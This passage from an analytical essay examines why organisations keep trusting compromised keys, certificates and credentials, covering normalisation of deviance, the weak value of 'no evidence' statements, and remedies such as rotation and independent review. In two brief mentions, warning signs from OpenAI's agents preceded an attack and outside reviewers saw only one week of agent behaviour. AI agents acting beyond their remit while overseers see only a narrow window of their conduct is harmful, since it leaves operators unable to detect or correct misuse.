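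Most owners of leaked web credentials hadn't replaced them within two weeks of a warning, even though issuing a new API key is easy. OpenAI twice replaced signing keys even though doing so caused its users considerable trouble. Both cases seem to contradict this explanation, but it still holds if the hard part of replacing an API key is finding every program that uses the old one. It also matters who bears the consequences. Users bore much of the inconvenience of OpenAI's decision, and website visitors may bear much of the harm when a company leaves a key in place.

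### Fear of blame, customers and markets

Fear of embarrassment explains why organisations stay silent about a compromise better than it explains why they go on trusting what was compromised. An owner who mainly fears embarrassment has no reason to keep using a compromised secret and should replace it quietly. DigiNotar did this in July 2011, when it revoked the first forged certificates on the day it found them and didn't tell its customers. But silence can prolong trust among everybody else, as it did for the people in Iran whose browsers still accepted DigiNotar's certificates.

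Fear can also stop people inside an organisation from asking for help. One developer in the survey by Krause and colleagues said a project leader had dismissed a whole team over a leak because he thought one member was involved. Another developer, interviewed separately, told nobody about a leak because he thought he knew what to do. The researchers judged that his remedy left the secrets open to misuse.

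After a breach, American companies often have a lawyer direct the investigation to try to keep its findings out of court. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, found that many of these lawyers discourage written reports. One lawyer estimated that the share of their own cases that produced a report had fallen from about three-quarters to about a quarter. An investigator described a long argument over whether to write in a report that a server "was vulnerable". Most of the lawyers thought clients were just as likely to follow spoken advice, but a sizeable minority disagreed. Without a report, a new employee has little chance of learning why an old key was dangerous.

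Companies may also replace secrets sooner when they expect outsiders to punish delay. Browser makers stopped trusting Entrust because it revoked certificates too slowly. In 2026, DigiCert revoked 33 certificates merely because it couldn't confirm who controlled them.

### Warnings that pass without harm

Vaughan is best known for her idea of the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept something they would once have treated as a fault. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose the Challenger accident as an example of misconduct because the official inquiry reported that managers had broken NASA's rules. But when she checked three of the most controversial decisions against NASA's records, she found that the managers had followed the rules completely.

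For years before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had been damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight with damage, the next one often had less or none, so the engineers thought they had solved the problem. When something worse happened, the circumstances were unusual enough that they didn't expect a repeat. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. Before the disaster, the shuttle had come back safely 24 times. When a large piece of foam hit Columbia in 2003, NASA had a long history of similar strikes, and the programme's manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it."

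NASA stopped flights for clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but was less willing to stop for ambiguous ones. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers advised against flying in the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, although the managers could have asked for proof that it was safe.

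If Vaughan's idea applies to compromised secrets, we would expect people to discuss the warnings openly, follow their procedures and react less each time. OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack fits this pattern fairly well. Its staff saw the agents' messages in May and June, repaired the damage after the crash in July and restarted the tests three days later. Dönitz also relaxed in March 1943, when his U-boats did well. DigiNotar fits badly, because it had no long history of forged certificates to get used to. The State Department is a clear exception, because its staff investigated an alert even though it had raised false alarms before.

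Complacency about secrets is also harder to defend than NASA's complacency about its boosters. Engineers could inspect the seals when the boosters came back after each flight, so they learned something from a safe flight, even if they read too much into it. The owner of a stolen key learns much less from a year with no visible misuse, because a competent thief tries not to leave traces.

### What "no evidence" is worth

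When a company says that it has found no evidence of a compromise, the value of the statement depends on two numbers. One is the chance of a compromise before anyone searched, *p*. The other is the chance that the search would have found a compromise if there was one, *d*. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*).

The numerator is the chance that there was a compromise and the search missed it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, whether or not there was a compromise. The formula assumes that the search never reports a compromise that didn't happen.

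If 1,000 companies each have a 30 per cent chance of a compromise, about 300 will have one. If their searches catch half of these, 150 companies will find the problem and the other 850 will announce that they have found no evidence of a compromise. But 150 of those 850, or about 18 per cent, will be compromised.

| Share of compromises the search would catch | Chance left, starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
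|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 28% | 57% |
| Half | 18% | 43% |
| Nine in ten | 4% | 13% |

Companies rarely publish an estimate of *d*, but one study gives an idea of its size. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues compared the alerts at an American supercomputing centre with 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. The network alerts couldn't have revealed four of the attacks. A search relying on those alerts alone would therefore have caught at most seven of the 11, so finding nothing would lower a 30 per cent chance of compromise to about 13 per cent at best. The true figure is probably less reassuring, because the 11 attacks are only those that somebody eventually discovered.

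The alerts also tend to record intruders who are very active once inside. In November 2021 an attacker got into one of the centre's servers at 3.42 in the morning and downloaded three files to it two minutes later. The server then tried to log in to other computers, which set off 1,069 alerts. A thief who had copied a key and left would have set off far fewer.

The value of a "no evidence" statement depends on what the company searched and whether the misuse would have shown up there. DigiNotar's search of its altered logs provided weak evidence, while Google's search of the public logs for forged eMudhra certificates provided much stronger evidence. How far back the records go also matters, since a search of the last 90 days can't find a theft from a year ago.

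"No evidence of misuse" leaves open whether someone took the secret, and "no evidence that customers were affected" may mean only that no customer has complained. The best companies say what they couldn't check. One developer whom Krause and colleagues interviewed admitted that somebody could have misused a leaked secret without his team noticing, and said he disliked not being certain.

Repeating a search doesn't necessarily help. Two independent searches that each catch half of all compromises will together catch three-quarters, so if both find nothing, a 30 per cent chance of compromise falls to about 10 per cent. But if the second search uses the same logs and methods, it will probably miss whatever the first one missed, and the chance stays near the 18 per cent that remained after the first. The German navy's five reviews of Enigma each looked again for another explanation of the incidents,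 so together they provided little more evidence than a single review.

### The case for waiting

Organisations have good reason not to react to every sign of a compromise. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the network monitor produced at least 24,000 alerts a day, and only about one in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. The centre's nine security staff could not have investigated them all. Even on the quietest days, dividing the alerts equally would have left them about 11 seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift. The centre has handled some alerts automatically since 2020.

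Nearly half of the alerts were what security staff call *benign triggers*, meaning that the software correctly detected something the organisation had a legitimate reason for. For example, the organisation may still run an outdated program because an important system needs it. Analysts who learn to dismiss such alerts are doing their job. But Alahmadi and colleagues found that the same experience can also wear down analysts' attention, so it can be hard to tell whether they are dismissing alerts out of good judgement or inattention.

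This argument is strongest for vague alerts. It doesn't excuse an owner whose own working API key arrives in an email from a researcher, because the key has certainly been exposed and only its misuse is in doubt.

Hasty replacement can do harm as well. Key rotation contributed to Microsoft's 2021 outage, and Alegeus went to court to stop DigiCert from cutting off its healthcare payment systems. When a secret protects something people depend on, a few days' delay may be safer, particularly if the owner can first block the most dangerous uses, as OpenAI did with notarization.

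Secrecy can protect an investigation. An intruder who loses one stolen password learns that someone has noticed, and may switch to another that the owner hasn't found, so it can make sense to wait a few hours and cancel everything at once. In wartime, a sudden change of Allied cipher could also have revealed to the Germans that the Allies were reading their messages. These reasons justify a short delay or telling few people, but not waiting for a full explanation. Yang and colleagues found that investigations took 53 days on average after an attack, although staff detected most attacks on the day they happened.

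In 2023, Microsoft did well to invalidate a stolen key before it knew how intruders had got it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking its encryption, and assigned a team to each. Nine months later it still didn't know the answer, but the key had long been invalid and no longer put customers at risk.

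Hindsight also makes past mistakes look more foolish than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them that one of the outcomes had happened, and they rated it more likely than people who didn't know how the war ended. Readers who know that the British had broken Enigma may find the clues of 1941 more obvious than the staff could have.

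Governments and journalists investigate organisations that wrongly trusted a compromised secret, but hardly anyone writes about those that ignored an odd log entry and were right to. The State Department's staff look wise because their alert turned out to be real. The known cases can therefore show how misplaced trust arises, but not how often trust is misplaced.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

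Issuer-side revocation, in which the company that issued a leaked credential cancels it, has some of the best direct evidence. The owner doesn't have to do anything. The issuer doesn't have to admit a mistake or search the owner's programs, so this avoids several of the problems. However, the owner's programs may stop working, and nobody has run an experiment comparing the total harm with and without automatic revocation.

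**Adequate logs** improve *d* directly. Microsoft's customers on cheaper licences lacked the log that alerted the State Department, so even a careful search of their records could have found nothing. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies include such logs at no extra charge. Somebody still has to read the logs, and Target's experience shows that an accurate alarm isn't always enough.

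**Independent review** has experimental support from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that these auditors systematically recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

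A security firm that depends on the company it investigates has the same conflict of interest as a pollution tester in that position, although the security firm often can't measure the answer directly. NASA's safety reviewers were only partly independent. After the Challenger accident, the official inquiry called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but its local safety staff still got their money from the programmes they were checking. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia inquiry, describes how the same pattern led to that accident 17 years after Challenger. NASA also had an outside safety panel, but it visited infrequently and heard about problems only if the engineers considered them serious. METR and Redwood had a similar limitation in 2026, when OpenAI asked them to examine only one week of its agents'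 behaviour.

There is less direct evidence for **routine rotation**, but a simple calculation supports it. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 45 days on average, even if nobody suspects a theft. Certificates that expire work the same way. Rotation helps with nearly all of the six explanations because nobody has to be convinced that a secret is compromised before it is replaced. It fails if the thief can obtain each new key, as John Walker did. Few developers seem to use it, and only 6 of the 109 in the survey by Krause and colleagues mentioned it.

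Organisations are widely advised to practise replacing keys, but the evidence for this mostly shows what happens when they don't. Four of the 14 developers Krause and colleagues interviewed complained that they had to follow an emergency procedure they had never used before. Their complaints, and the trouble Alegeus and Microsoft had, suggest that practice would help, but they don't show how much. A company can measure this by replacing a key that nobody has stolen and recording how long it takes and which programs stop working.
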